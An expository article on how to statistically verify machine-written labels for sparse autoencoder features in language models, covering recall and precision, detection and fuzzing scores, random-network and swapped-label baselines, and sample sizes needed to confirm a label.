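# Sample sizes and budgets for verifying the labels of millions of learned features

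## What is a feature label, and what would confirm it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few parts drawn from a large set. Each part, called a feature, is one unit of the SAE. The unit is zero on most text, and the feature "fires" where it is positive. An SAE's features make up its dictionary. Many features fire on text with something recognisable in common, such as mentions of a particular bridge. The feature's label is a short description of what that text has in common. Training does not produce labels, so a person or a language model has to write each one afterwards by looking at where the feature fires, and may get it wrong.

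SAEs are useful because a language model's own units are hard to interpret. At each layer, the model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, $x$, and a single position in that list often responds to unrelated things. An SAE turns $x$ into a much longer list, which *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) writes as $f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$. $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ hold numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a simple function that sets weak values to zero. A second learned matrix then rebuilds $x$ from $f(x)$. Training favors an accurate rebuild with few non-zero entries in $f(x)$, so each token is represented as a sum of a small number of features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Its SAEs had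 up to 34 million features, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

One of those features shows how researchers arrive at a label. It fired on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in a Python program. It also fired on the same typo in C and Scheme code, but not in ordinary English. Division by zero and invalid function inputs made it fire too. The researchers described it as a feature for errors in code, but added that they had not shown it to cover every kind of error. They suspected that other features handle other kinds.

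That is a lot of work for one label, and the SAEs in the Gemma Scope 2 release have from about 16,000 to a million features each. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. At one minute per feature, a full-time worker would need about eight years to check a million labels and about 280 years to check 34 million. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, call manual inspection infeasible even for 16,384 to 262,144 features, which they consider the typical range, and say that studies usually inspect around a hundred by hand. Language models therefore write the labels and do most of the grading.

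### How a machine writes and grades a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline for labeling features, which they first posted in 2024. The pipeline runs the model and its SAE over a large sample of web text and records where every feature fires. For each feature, it then picks a few dozen short excerpts on which the feature fires (activating examples), marks the tokens responsible, and lists how strongly the feature fired on each. It passes all this to a language model, called the explainer, which returns a label.

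The label depends on which excerpts the explainer receives. For one feature, the excerpts with the strongest firing led to a label about buffers, things that separate or shield. Excerpts from the whole range of firing strengths led to a wider label that also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and it predicted the feature's firing better. For another feature, the strongest excerpts gave the better label, a clear one about food and leftovers, while the full range gave a vague one about prepositions and articles that predicted firing barely better than chance.

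The last step is grading. Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a binary classifier, a rule that sorts text by whether the feature fires on it. A second language model, the judge, applies the rule. An older method, simulation, has a model predict how strongly the feature fires at every token and correlates the predictions with the real values. Paulo and colleagues argue that knowing when a feature fires captures most of what there is to predict, because it is zero almost everywhere, and yes-or-no questions take much less compute.

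The pipeline from the research group EleutherAI has a judge test each label in two ways. Detection scoring tests whether the label picks out the right kind of passage. The judge receives the label and a shuffled handful of excerpts, some on which the feature activates and some on which it doesn't, and marks whether each one matches the label. Fuzzing scoring tests whether the label picks out the right words. The judge sees excerpts with certain tokens highlighted and decides whether the highlighting fits the label. To make wrong highlights, EleutherAI marked randomly chosen tokens on which the feature had not activated.

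A label's fuzzing and detection scores can differ widely. One label in the paper, which begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. In fuzzing, "is" was highlighted, so the judge could recognize that the label fit. In detection, the sentences had no highlighting, and the label was little help because linking verbs also appear in many kinds of text that don't activate this feature.

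Even with a plain label, whether a text matches is a judgment that depends on who or what is judging. The worked examples in both of the pipeline's judging prompts use the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". In the detection prompt, the example answers count a sentence about a tackle and a guard as a match but a sentence about a defensive end as no match, although all three are football positions and none is a tight end. A strict reading of "specifically" would reject both sentences, and a loose one would accept both. The fuzzing prompt includes the tackle-and-guard sentence with those two positions highlighted, and the example answer is "correct".

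Researchers still use the same basic test. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models each write descriptions and test the other's, on articles that were not used to write them. The test set includes random excerpts on which the feature does not fire, as well as hard negatives, which are non-firing excerpts chosen because they resemble the activating ones. Here, the hard negatives are excerpts on which a feature with a similar direction in the SAE fires. Kim and colleagues object that when language models both write and grade labels, their errors may go unnoticed. Having each model test the other's descriptions partly addresses this objection, but both models may miss the same errors.

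### Four kinds of excerpt

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats a label as the claim that a unit fires on "all and only" the text the label describes. By this standard, a feature's label is wrong if the feature doesn't fire on some matching text or fires on anything else.

In an invented example, a feature is labeled "harmful requests" and tested on a collection of 10,000 excerpts. The feature counts as firing on an excerpt if it fires on at least one of its tokens, and we assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes. Each excerpt then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the feature fires on it and whether the label applies to it.

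| | Matches the label | Does not match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Feature is silent | 90 | 9,810 | 9,900 |
| Total | 180 | 9,820 | 10,000 |

The feature's firing rate, the share of excerpts on which it is active, is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Three other rates describe the label:

- **Label recall** is the share of activating examples that match the label: 90 of 100, or 90%.
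- **The false-positive rate** is the share of non-activating examples that match the label: 90 of 9,900, or about 0.9%.
- **Label precision** is the share of matching text on which the feature fires: 90 of 180, or 50%.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) expresses label recall as the probability of the concept given that the unit is active, and label precision as the probability that the unit is active given the concept. Recall is computed from the top row of the table and precision from the first column. Templeton and colleagues call recall "specificity" and precision "sensitivity". A reader who knows medical tests might expect the reverse if the feature is the thing to be predicted.

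The three rates are tied together. If $f$ is the firing rate, $r$ the label recall and $q$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{label precision} = \frac{f r}{f r + (1-f)\,q}.$$

The numerator is the share of all text that both activates the feature and matches the label. The denominator adds the share that matches the label without activating the feature. In the invented example, both shares are 0.9% of all excerpts, so the fraction is one half. The feature misses half its concept even with a false-positive rate under 1%, because silent excerpts outnumber activating ones by 99 to 1.

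The balanced score, a common summary, hides this. It is accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of activating and non-activating examples, which equals the average of label recall and one minus the false-positive rate. For the table above, it is about 95%.

Measuring only recall favors vague labels. Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit fires on the two dogs and the cat. The label "animal" has perfect recall, since everything that fires the unit is an animal, but its precision is only 50%. The label "dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 67%. Only "pet" scores 100% on both. A checker who looks only at activating examples measures only recall, and so could not tell "pet" from "animal". Gao and colleagues describe the same failure in text. A feature fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a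 label covering every use of "stop" still got a high score under simulation. They expect such failures to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

Recall also depends on what counts as firing. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate about a thousand activations for each of four features. The labelled concept was almost always present when a feature fired strongly, but less often when it fired weakly. For example, their Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. A table that counted only strong firing would therefore show a higher recall for the same label.

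### What firing and silence each allow

People use labels to draw conclusions in two directions. The first is from firing to presence. When the harmful-request feature fires, they conclude that the text contains a harmful request. In the table, that conclusion is right 90 times in 100, which is the label recall.

The second inference is that if the feature stayed silent, the excerpt contains no harmful request. This is true of 9,810 of the 9,900 silent excerpts, or 99.1%, but 98.2% of all excerpts contain no harmful request anyway. Among silent excerpts, the share with harmful requests drops from 1.8% to 0.9%. It halves because label precision is 50%. With perfect precision it would fall to zero, and with a precision of 10% it would hardly change. Someone relying on this feature to catch harmful requests would miss 90 of the 180.

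Some labels that score well on automated tests still have poor precision. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model a feature's activating examples, asked it for new texts of the same kind, and counted how often the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (about 2%) fired on a fifth or fewer. These figures only approximate label precision, because the model wrote the new texts from the examples without seeing the label. They also exclude features with fewer than fifteen activating examples in two million tokens. Human raters found the new texts that did not activate the feature nearly as similar to the original examples as genuine activating examples were.

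One known cause is feature absorption. Training favours few active features per token, so when a narrow feature such as "algebra" fires, a broader "math" feature may not. Every example of the math feature firing still looks like mathematics, so the gap shows up only in text where the feature should have fired but did not.

Older labels, which described single neurons rather than SAE features, did worse. Huang and colleagues tested 300 labels that an automated score had ranked among the best and found an average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50.

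### Why one direction costs more

Finding out whether a feature fires takes no judgment. The formula for $f(x)$ gives the value of every feature in the dictionary at once, so one pass over a body of text records every firing of every feature exactly. Each record holds only for a token in its context, though. Tian and colleagues found many features that stopped firing on their own activating examples when they cut the text to a short snippet.

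A person or a language model has to read a text to tell whether it matches a label. Each excerpt costs little, well under a cent with the cheaper models, but the cost recurs with every excerpt and every label.

Label recall is manageable to measure because the pass over the text has already listed the activating examples, so a checker can draw some at random and have a judge read them. Label precision needs text that matches the label whether or not the feature fired on it, and no list of such text exists. The checker can have a judge look for matches among silent excerpts, but only 1 in 110 of those in the table matches. The checker can instead have matching text written, but Templeton and colleagues report that they had more difficulty measuring this side at scale because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias. They settled for a basic check, finding that the Golden Gate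 Bridge feature fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. Gao and colleagues call precision "extremely expensive" to evaluate with GPT-4 as the simulator.

### The vocabulary of testing

Any check uses only a sample of excerpts, so a bad label will sometimes match several in a row by luck. To account for this, a statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a default assumption that the evidence has to overcome. For a label, the null hypothesis is that the label falls short of a numerical standard, for example that its recall is 50% or less. The tester also fixes a rule in advance, such as confirming the label if at least 9 of 10 randomly drawn activating examples match it. The 50% threshold and the 9-of-10 rule are only illustrations.

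Such a rule can go wrong in two ways. A type I error is confirming a bad label. If the true recall is exactly 50%, the chance of 9 or more matches in 10 is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. A type II error is failing to confirm a good label. Huang and colleagues use the same terms for individual texts on which a label wrongly predicts firing or silence, but here they refer to a tester's mistakes in judging a label.

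Power is the probability that a test confirms a good label. If the true recall is 90%, at least 9 of 10 examples will match about 74% of the time, so about one such label in four fails. Loosening the rule to 8 of 10 raises the power to 93%, but it also raises the chance of confirming a label with 50% recall to more than 5%. Increasing the power while also reducing false confirmations requires a larger sample. A label that fails a test with low power may still be good.

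A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples. If 18 of 20 activating examples match the label, the interval for label recall is about 68% to 99%. If 90 of 100 match, it narrows to about 82% to 95%. Neither sample can be used to estimate label precision, because both include only excerpts on which the feature fired.

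## What score would a worthless label get?

The number of examples a label needs depends on what score would count as no evidence. An obvious candidate is 0.5, the average balanced score of a judge who flips a coin. A label unrelated to the feature also scores 0.5 on average. If it fits a share $m$ of all text, it fits a share $m$ of the activating examples and the same share of the others, so its balanced score is $\tfrac{1}{2}(m + 1 - m) = 0.5$ for any $m$.

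This holds only for balanced tests. If a checker measures recall alone, a label unconnected to the feature scores $m$. In a collection where 95% of the text is English, a recall of 90% is no evidence for the label "written in English". In the invented collection above, where 1.8% of excerpts contain harmful requests, a recall of 10% would be strong evidence that the feature is related to them, though the label would still be poor.

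### Labels swapped in from other features

Another way to get a worthless label is to take a real one from a different feature. The judge, the excerpts and the style of the label stay the same, and only the label's connection to the feature is removed. Scoring these swapped labels can reveal faults that comparing against a coin flip's score of 0.5 cannot. For example, if odd formatting lets the judge identify the activating examples, swapped labels will also score above 0.5.

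Paulo and colleagues report a median score of 0.51 for random labels on both fuzzing and detection, about what coin flips would get. Real labels had medians of about 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. They don't explain how they made the random labels for this comparison, but in another test they shuffled the real labels among the features of a layer.

The scores of random labels, which belong to other features, vary much more than a coin-flipper's. The paper's standard test uses 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples per feature. A coin-flipper would score above 0.56 on it about 4% of the time, but a quarter of the random labels scored above 0.58 on detection. Some of them presumably fit by luck, since a label about common verbs will partly fit many features that respond to grammar. A tester who set the passing score at 0.56 would confirm more than a quarter of the random labels.

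If the random scores roughly follow a bell curve, only one random label in twenty would score above about 0.67. More than a quarter of the real labels score below that threshold. Reading more excerpts per label would barely lower it, because most of the spread comes from differences between labels and features rather than from chance in which excerpts are drawn.

A label can also easily outscore one swapped in from an unrelated feature. Outscoring a label from a feature with a similar direction is harder, and Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels could not be used to distinguish such features.

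### Labels that are too broad

A label that fits every activating example can score far above 0.5 even if it also fits many other excerpts. Suppose a feature fires only on misspelled variable names, which occur in 0.1% of excerpts, and its label is "computer code", which fits 5%. Recall is 100% and the false-positive rate is about 4.9%, so the balanced score is about 0.975, although label precision is 2%.

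Random non-activating examples cause this problem. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features fire on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random excerpt is unlikely to contain even the word that sets the feature off. The test therefore cannot show whether the feature fires on that word everywhere or only in certain contexts. One of their labels, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The judge could tell highlighted links from other highlighted text, but could not predict which part of a link would make the feature fire.

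The baseline here should be a deliberately broader label, scored on the same excerpts, including hard negatives. If "computer code" scores as well as "misspelled variable names", the test provides no evidence for the extra detail.

### Features of random networks

Three groups of researchers have labeled features that were partly or wholly random, but they randomized different things, which affects what their results mean. In an SAE, the encoder ($W_{\text{enc}}$ in the formula above) determines when each feature fires. The decoder, the matrix that rebuilds the model's activity, determines what each feature contributes when it fires.

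Paulo and colleagues used a trained language model with a completely random SAE. The encoder had 131,072 random directions, and only the 50 features with the strongest response fired on each token. The decoder was the transpose of the encoder. Labels for these features had a median score of 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than random labels.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the reverse. They trained SAEs in the usual way, but on language models with random weights. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and built three random versions:

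- the original starting weights, from before any training;
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that stand for each token when it enters the model.

One control kept the trained model but replaced the embeddings with new random numbers each time a token occurred, so the same token never had the same embedding twice.

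They then labeled 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models.

Many features from the random models were simple. One fired on the word "papers" and another on "trainers". This is probably because a token enters the model as the same list of numbers each time, and random layers scramble the list without erasing it, so a trained SAE can still pick the token out. In the control, a token's list is not the same each time. Heap and colleagues tested related ideas in toy models but did not settle the cause.

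They also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's firing was spread across tokens. Entropy is low when nearly all the firing is on one token. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, and some features in the largest model had both a wide spread and a high-scoring label. In the random versions of that model, features with a wider spread generally had worse-scoring labels.

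Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and froze part of the SAE. They built three baselines:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder trains normally.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the decoder directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random start. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
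- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, and only the firing thresholds and the decoder are learned.

The language model GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 features per variant, working from up to 15 of each feature's strongest activating examples. A second copy then used each label to try to separate 50 activating examples from 50 random non-activating ones. In the headline result, the baselines scored 0.87 and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. For one common SAE design, the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.88, but only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's features scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues ran this test once, so the small gaps have no error bars.

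| Baseline | Language model | When features fire | Label scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random SAE (Paulo and colleagues) | Trained | Random | 0.54–0.55, against 0.74–0.76 |
| Frozen Encoder (Korznikov and colleagues) | Trained | Random, with learned thresholds | About 30% of features above 0.7 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder (Korznikov and colleagues) | Trained | Learned | 0.88, against 0.90 |
| Random transformers (Heap and colleagues) | Random | Learned | Close to trained in the largest model |

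Scores were high with a trained encoder and low with a random one. That makes sense, because a label describes when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. The 0.87 therefore does not mean that random firing patterns are as easy to label as learned ones.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have essentially no chance of coming within the 0.8 limit of an arbitrary target direction. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its start can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target, whereas two random directions in this model would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

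### A true label for a feature the model never learned

A label can correctly describe when its feature fires even if the model never learned that feature, though people often take these results to settle both claims. The "papers" feature comes from an untrained network, which has learned nothing, yet its label correctly names the word "papers". The same is true of any random direction whose firing someone manages to describe correctly.

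Labels on random networks can also be false. In one of the randomized models, a feature's strongest examples were all on "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A good test should pass the "papers" label and fail this one, although neither feature was learned.

Korznikov and colleagues tested a separate question, whether SAEs find real features, on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. They gave each SAE a dictionary of exactly that size. In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. All four were worst at finding rare features, whose labels are also the hardest to check.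 The artificial features occurred independently, unlike those in real text, so the percentages may not carry over, but an SAE can still rebuild its input fairly well from units that mostly do not match the true features.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar problems, and that an explanation should have to beat explicit rival hypotheses. One rival is that a network with random weights would give the same result. Partly trained networks, networks with a single block randomized, and shuffled labels each test a different rival.

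The paper demonstrates this with probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. Probes on the language model BERT distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing at every layer. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT.

The same test works for labels. Score the real label, then score $B$ labels from other features on the same excerpts, and compute

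$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of swapped labels that score at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

A small $p$ means that an unconnected label would rarely score so well. With 20 swapped labels, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is far too coarse for testing a million labels at once. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection with 100 excerpts costs about $590 per 100,000 features with Llama 70B as the judge, so testing 20 swapped labels for each feature would add nearly $12,000. Pooling swapped scores across features is cheaper, but assumes that a wrong label is equally likely to fit any of them.

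The salmon comparison is weaker for random networks. The salmon had no response to find, but the "papers" feature does fire on "papers", so a high score for its label is correct. Scores stayed near chance when there was no pattern to describe, as in Heap and colleagues' control. The mistake is to treat a high label score as evidence of learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classes this kind of error as a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim.

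Another of the paper's concerns, that incompatible explanations can fit the same data equally well, applies directly to labels. "The word 'papers'" and "written documents" both fit most of the excerpts on which that feature fires, and few random excerpts match either. Beating swapped labels would therefore not show which label is right. To find out, a checker needs excerpts on which the two disagree, such as a passage about a contract that never uses the word "papers".

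The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them. Someone who uses labels only to browse a dictionary for features worth studying doesn't need a null.

### Which null for which claim

To test the claim that a label describes when its feature fires, the best null is to score labels swapped in from other features in the same layer, using the same judge and excerpts. The bar should be a score that few swapped labels reach, rather than 0.5. For detection in the data above, that score was near 0.67. If the checker measures only recall, the null is the rate at which the label matches random text. Beating either null shows only that the label has some connection to the feature. To support its details, the label also has to beat a broader label on hard negatives.

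To test whether the model learned a feature, a better null is an SAE trained in the same way on a randomized copy of the model. The label score is the wrong measure for this. The copy keeps the trained embeddings, so the comparison isolates what the later layers learned. The researcher can then check whether a feature with the same firing pattern appears in the copy. A "papers" feature probably would, so finding one in the trained model is weak evidence of learning. A feature that fires on many different words with a shared meaning, and has no counterpart in the copy, is much stronger evidence.

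## How many activating examples does one label need?

The number depends mostly on how far the lowest acceptable recall is below the recall of a good label. Eight activating examples are usually enough to tell a label with 90% recall from one with 50%, but telling 90% from 80% takes about 80 examples. These figures apply if the checker draws examples at random from everywhere the feature fires and the judge makes no mistakes.

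The examples also have to be ones the explainer didn't see when writing the label. A label will naturally fit the excerpts it was based on, so those can't count as evidence. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* sets aside about 500,000 tokens of separate text for its tests.

Writing a label and testing it require different numbers of examples. Paulo and colleagues found that labels stopped improving once the explainer saw about 40 examples. The median detection score was 0.71 with 10 examples, 0.74 with 40 and 0.73 with 60. The sample sizes below are all for testing.

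### Telling a good label from a mediocre one

Let $p$ be a label's true recall. If a checker reads $n$ independent activating examples, the share that match the label will be $p$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Unless $n$ is small, the share roughly follows a bell curve.

The checker then chooses two rates. The null rate, $p_0$, is a recall that isn't good enough, and the target rate, $p_1$, is the recall of a label worth confirming. A label at $p_0$ should pass no more than 5% of the time, which puts the pass mark $c$ at 1.645 standard deviations above $p_0$. A label at $p_1$ should pass 80% of the time, which puts $c$ at 0.842 standard deviations below $p_1$:

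$$c = p_0 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}} = p_1 - 0.842\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2.$$

For a null rate of 0.7 and a target of 0.9, the numerator is about 1.006 and the denominator is 0.2. Squaring the fraction gives an $n$ of about 25.3, which rounds up to 26.

The bell curve is only an approximation, so the table compares its answer for a target of 0.9 with the answer from the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each number of matches.

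| Null rate | Examples by the formula | Smallest exact test | Chance that a label at the null rate passes | Chance that a label with 90% recall passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 7 of 8 | 3.5% | 81% |
| 0.6 | 13 | 12 of 14 | 4.0% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 26 | 24 of 28 | 4.7% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 83 | 72 of 82 | 4.6% | 81% |

The formula is close but sometimes gives too few examples. With 26 examples and a null rate of 0.7, the pass mark has to be 23, and a label with 90% recall reaches it only 74% of the time, so the checker needs two more examples.

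A slightly larger sample can have less power. The 9-of-10 rule from earlier has less power than the 7-of-8 test in the table, because the pass mark must be a whole number and 8 in 10 would be slightly too lenient.

The required number of examples rises increasingly fast as the two rates get closer. Moving the null rate from 0.8 to 0.85 raises the formula's result from 83 examples to 283.

Passing the test rules out the null rate but doesn't show that the label reaches the target. A label with a true recall of 80% would still get 24 or more matches in 28 about 31% of the time. Someone who needs to exclude such labels has to use the last row of the table.

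These null rates are quality standards and are much harder to beat than the match rate of an unrelated label. If a label fits 5% of random text, one matching example is enough to show some connection to the feature at the 5% error limit. A checker can also save some reading by stopping early, for instance after the fifth mismatch in the 28-example test.

### When every example matches

There is a simpler rule for a checker who wants to see no mismatches at all. A label with recall $p$ matches $n$ independent examples in a row with probability $p^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

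$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p}.$$

At 95% confidence, 29 matches in a row show that a label's recall is above 0.90, 59 show that it is above 0.95, and 299 show that it is above 0.99. A label with a recall of exactly 0.90 would still match 29 examples in a row slightly less than 5% of the time.

The rule also gives the smallest sample that can reject a null rate of 0.5, which is $\log_2(1/\alpha)$ examples, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. For a 5% error rate, that is five examples. With only four, a label with 50% recall gets a perfect result one time in 16, or 6.25%, so even a perfect result is not enough. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) derives this minimum for a different kind of explanation, which scores how much each part of an input mattered to a model's output.

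The zero-failure rule rejects many good labels, and one misreading by the judge is enough to fail even a perfect one. A label with 95% recall matches 29 examples in a row only 23% of the time, and one with 99% recall does so 75% of the time. If one mismatch is allowed, the sample must grow to 46 examples to show, as before, that recall is above 90%. A label with 99% recall then passes 92% of the time, but one with 95% recall still passes only 32% of the time.

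### What an interval adds

An interval gives more information than a pass or fail. If 40 of 50 activating examples match the label, the Wilson interval, a standard approximation, for the label's recall is about 0.67 to 0.89. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage, is 0.66 to 0.90. So the label might miss anywhere from a tenth to a third of the feature's activations.

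Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many examples. With 160 matches in 200 examples, the Wilson interval runs from 0.74 to 0.85. Two hundred examples is far more than most automated tests use, and the interval is still 11 percentage points wide.

An interval describes uncertainty about how well one label fits, but a different sample might also have led to a different label. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) addresses this with a bootstrap, drawing new samples from the original data with replacement. For each new sample, the method chooses the best concept from a fixed list. It then reports the concepts chosen most often, adding concepts until their combined count reaches a threshold.

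If "pet" won 70 times in 100 and "dog" won 25, a threshold of 90 would keep both. The checker could then look for examples that tell the two apart. This method is harder to use with a language model as the explainer, because it would have to write a new label for each sample, and two differently worded labels might mean the same thing.

### Weak firing as well as strong

Label recall covers all text that makes the feature fire, including text on which it fires weakly, so a sample of only the strongest examples gives a biased estimate, however large it is. Researchers have often oversampled strong examples. Paulo and colleagues explain that studies using simulation did so to reduce random variation without making more predictions, because each one was expensive, although this introduced bias.

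Their own test sorts a feature's activating examples by strength, divides them into ten equal groups (deciles) and takes 10 from each. Because the deciles are equal in size, the overall match rate is still a fair estimate of recall. The sample also shows at which activation strengths a label fails. Suppose a label fits every example except those in the weakest decile. It would match 90 of 100 examples and pass a test against a null rate of 0.8, but the breakdown by decile would show 0 matches out of 10 in the weakest.

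Ten examples per decile are enough to expose a failure like that, but not to confirm a label within a decile. Ten matches out of ten are still consistent with a true match rate of 0.74, because $0.74^{10}$ is about 0.05. Telling a 90% match rate from a 70% one in every decile would take 28 examples in each, or 280 in total.

Paulo and colleagues also compared labels written from the strongest examples with labels written from the whole range. Labels from the strongest examples had slightly lower median scores (0.73 against 0.77 on fuzzing, and 0.72 against 0.74 on detection). They were better at rejecting non-activating text but worse at recognizing weak firing, especially in the lowest deciles. Labels from the whole range also did worse in those deciles, but the drop was smaller.

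The difference can be large for a single feature. The narrow "buffer" label described earlier scored 0.74 on detection, while the wider one scored 0.93. For the food feature, the label from the strongest examples scored 0.89 and the vague one 0.54. However a label was written, it needs testing on the whole range, because a test on the strongest examples alone would have missed the narrow "buffer" label's failures.

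Accuracy also falls as firing weakens for transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict the output of one part of a network from its input. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* that it fell more slowly for transcoders than for SAEs. A label checked only on strong firing may therefore be more misleading for some dictionaries than for others.

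Someone who plans to act only when a feature fires strongly doesn't need to check weak examples. The label should then include the firing threshold, and the checker should sample evenly from all examples above it.

### Several excerpts from one document

The sample sizes so far assume that examples are independent, but excerpts from the same document often aren't. A feature may fire on five excerpts from an article about the Golden Gate Bridge. If the label fits one of them, it probably fits all five, so reading the other four adds little evidence that the label is correct.

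Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, $1 + (m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number of excerpts taken from each document and $r$ is the correlation between the results for two excerpts from the same document. The correlation is 1 if the two results always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than results from different documents. Dividing the total number of excerpts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

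Suppose a checker reads 50 excerpts, five from each of 10 documents, and $r$ is 0.5. The design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$, so the 50 excerpts give about as much information as 17 independent ones. If 40 of the 50 match, the interval for recall is roughly 0.56 to 0.93, compared with 0.67 to 0.89 if the excerpts were independent. The test that needed 28 independent examples would need 84 excerpts.

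*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) handles the same problem in tests of how faithfully language models explain their own answers. The tests use several altered versions of each original example, and results for versions of the same example are correlated, so treating them as independent would make the confidence intervals too narrow. The paper therefore resamples the original examples, keeping all versions of each one together. Someone checking labels can resample whole documents in the same way.

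Taking only one excerpt from each document is simpler, but some pipelines make this difficult. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) cut a 31-token window around each activation and note that windows may overlap. If a feature fires on two neighboring tokens, the two windows share 30 of their 31 tokens. If 64 windows came from 16 stretches of text, four from each, and $r$ were 0.8, they would be worth about 19 independent examples.

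None of these papers reports $r$ for feature labels. A checker could estimate it by pooling results from many labels and comparing how often two excerpts agree when they come from the same document and when they don't. It probably varies between features, and is likely to be higher for one that fires on a topic than for one that fires on a punctuation mark.

### What published tests can detect

Published tests use 4 to 100 activating examples per feature. The last two columns of the table below show what each test can establish about a single label. These figures assume that the excerpts are independent, the judge makes no errors and the test uses its full number of examples. They also assume that each sample is drawn at random from the part of the firing range it covers.

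| Test | Activating examples | Non-activating examples | Recall shown by a perfect result | Chance of confirming 90% recall against a null rate of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues, SAE labels | 100, from all deciles | 100 | Above 0.97 | 88% |
| Kurochkin and colleagues | Up to 64, from the stronger half | Up to 64 | Above 0.95, stronger half only | 69%, stronger half only |
| Paulo and colleagues, transcoder comparison | 50, from all deciles | 50 | Above 0.94 | 62% |
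| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Up to 50, from all quartiles | 50 random, up to 50 hard | Above 0.94 | 62% |
| Chunk-level SAEs | 4 | 4 | Above 0.47 | None |
| SAEBench default | 4, mostly strong | 10 | Above 0.47 | None |

Only the test with 100 activating examples has more than an 80% chance of confirming that a label with 90% recall exceeds 80%. Reliably separating 90% recall from 85% takes nearly 300 examples. With 50, a checker can separate 90% from 70% about 98% of the time, but would fail to confirm more than a third of the labels with 90% recall if the bar were 80%. The transcoder test uses only five examples from each decile, so even five matches out of five are consistent with a true rate as low as 0.55 in that decile.

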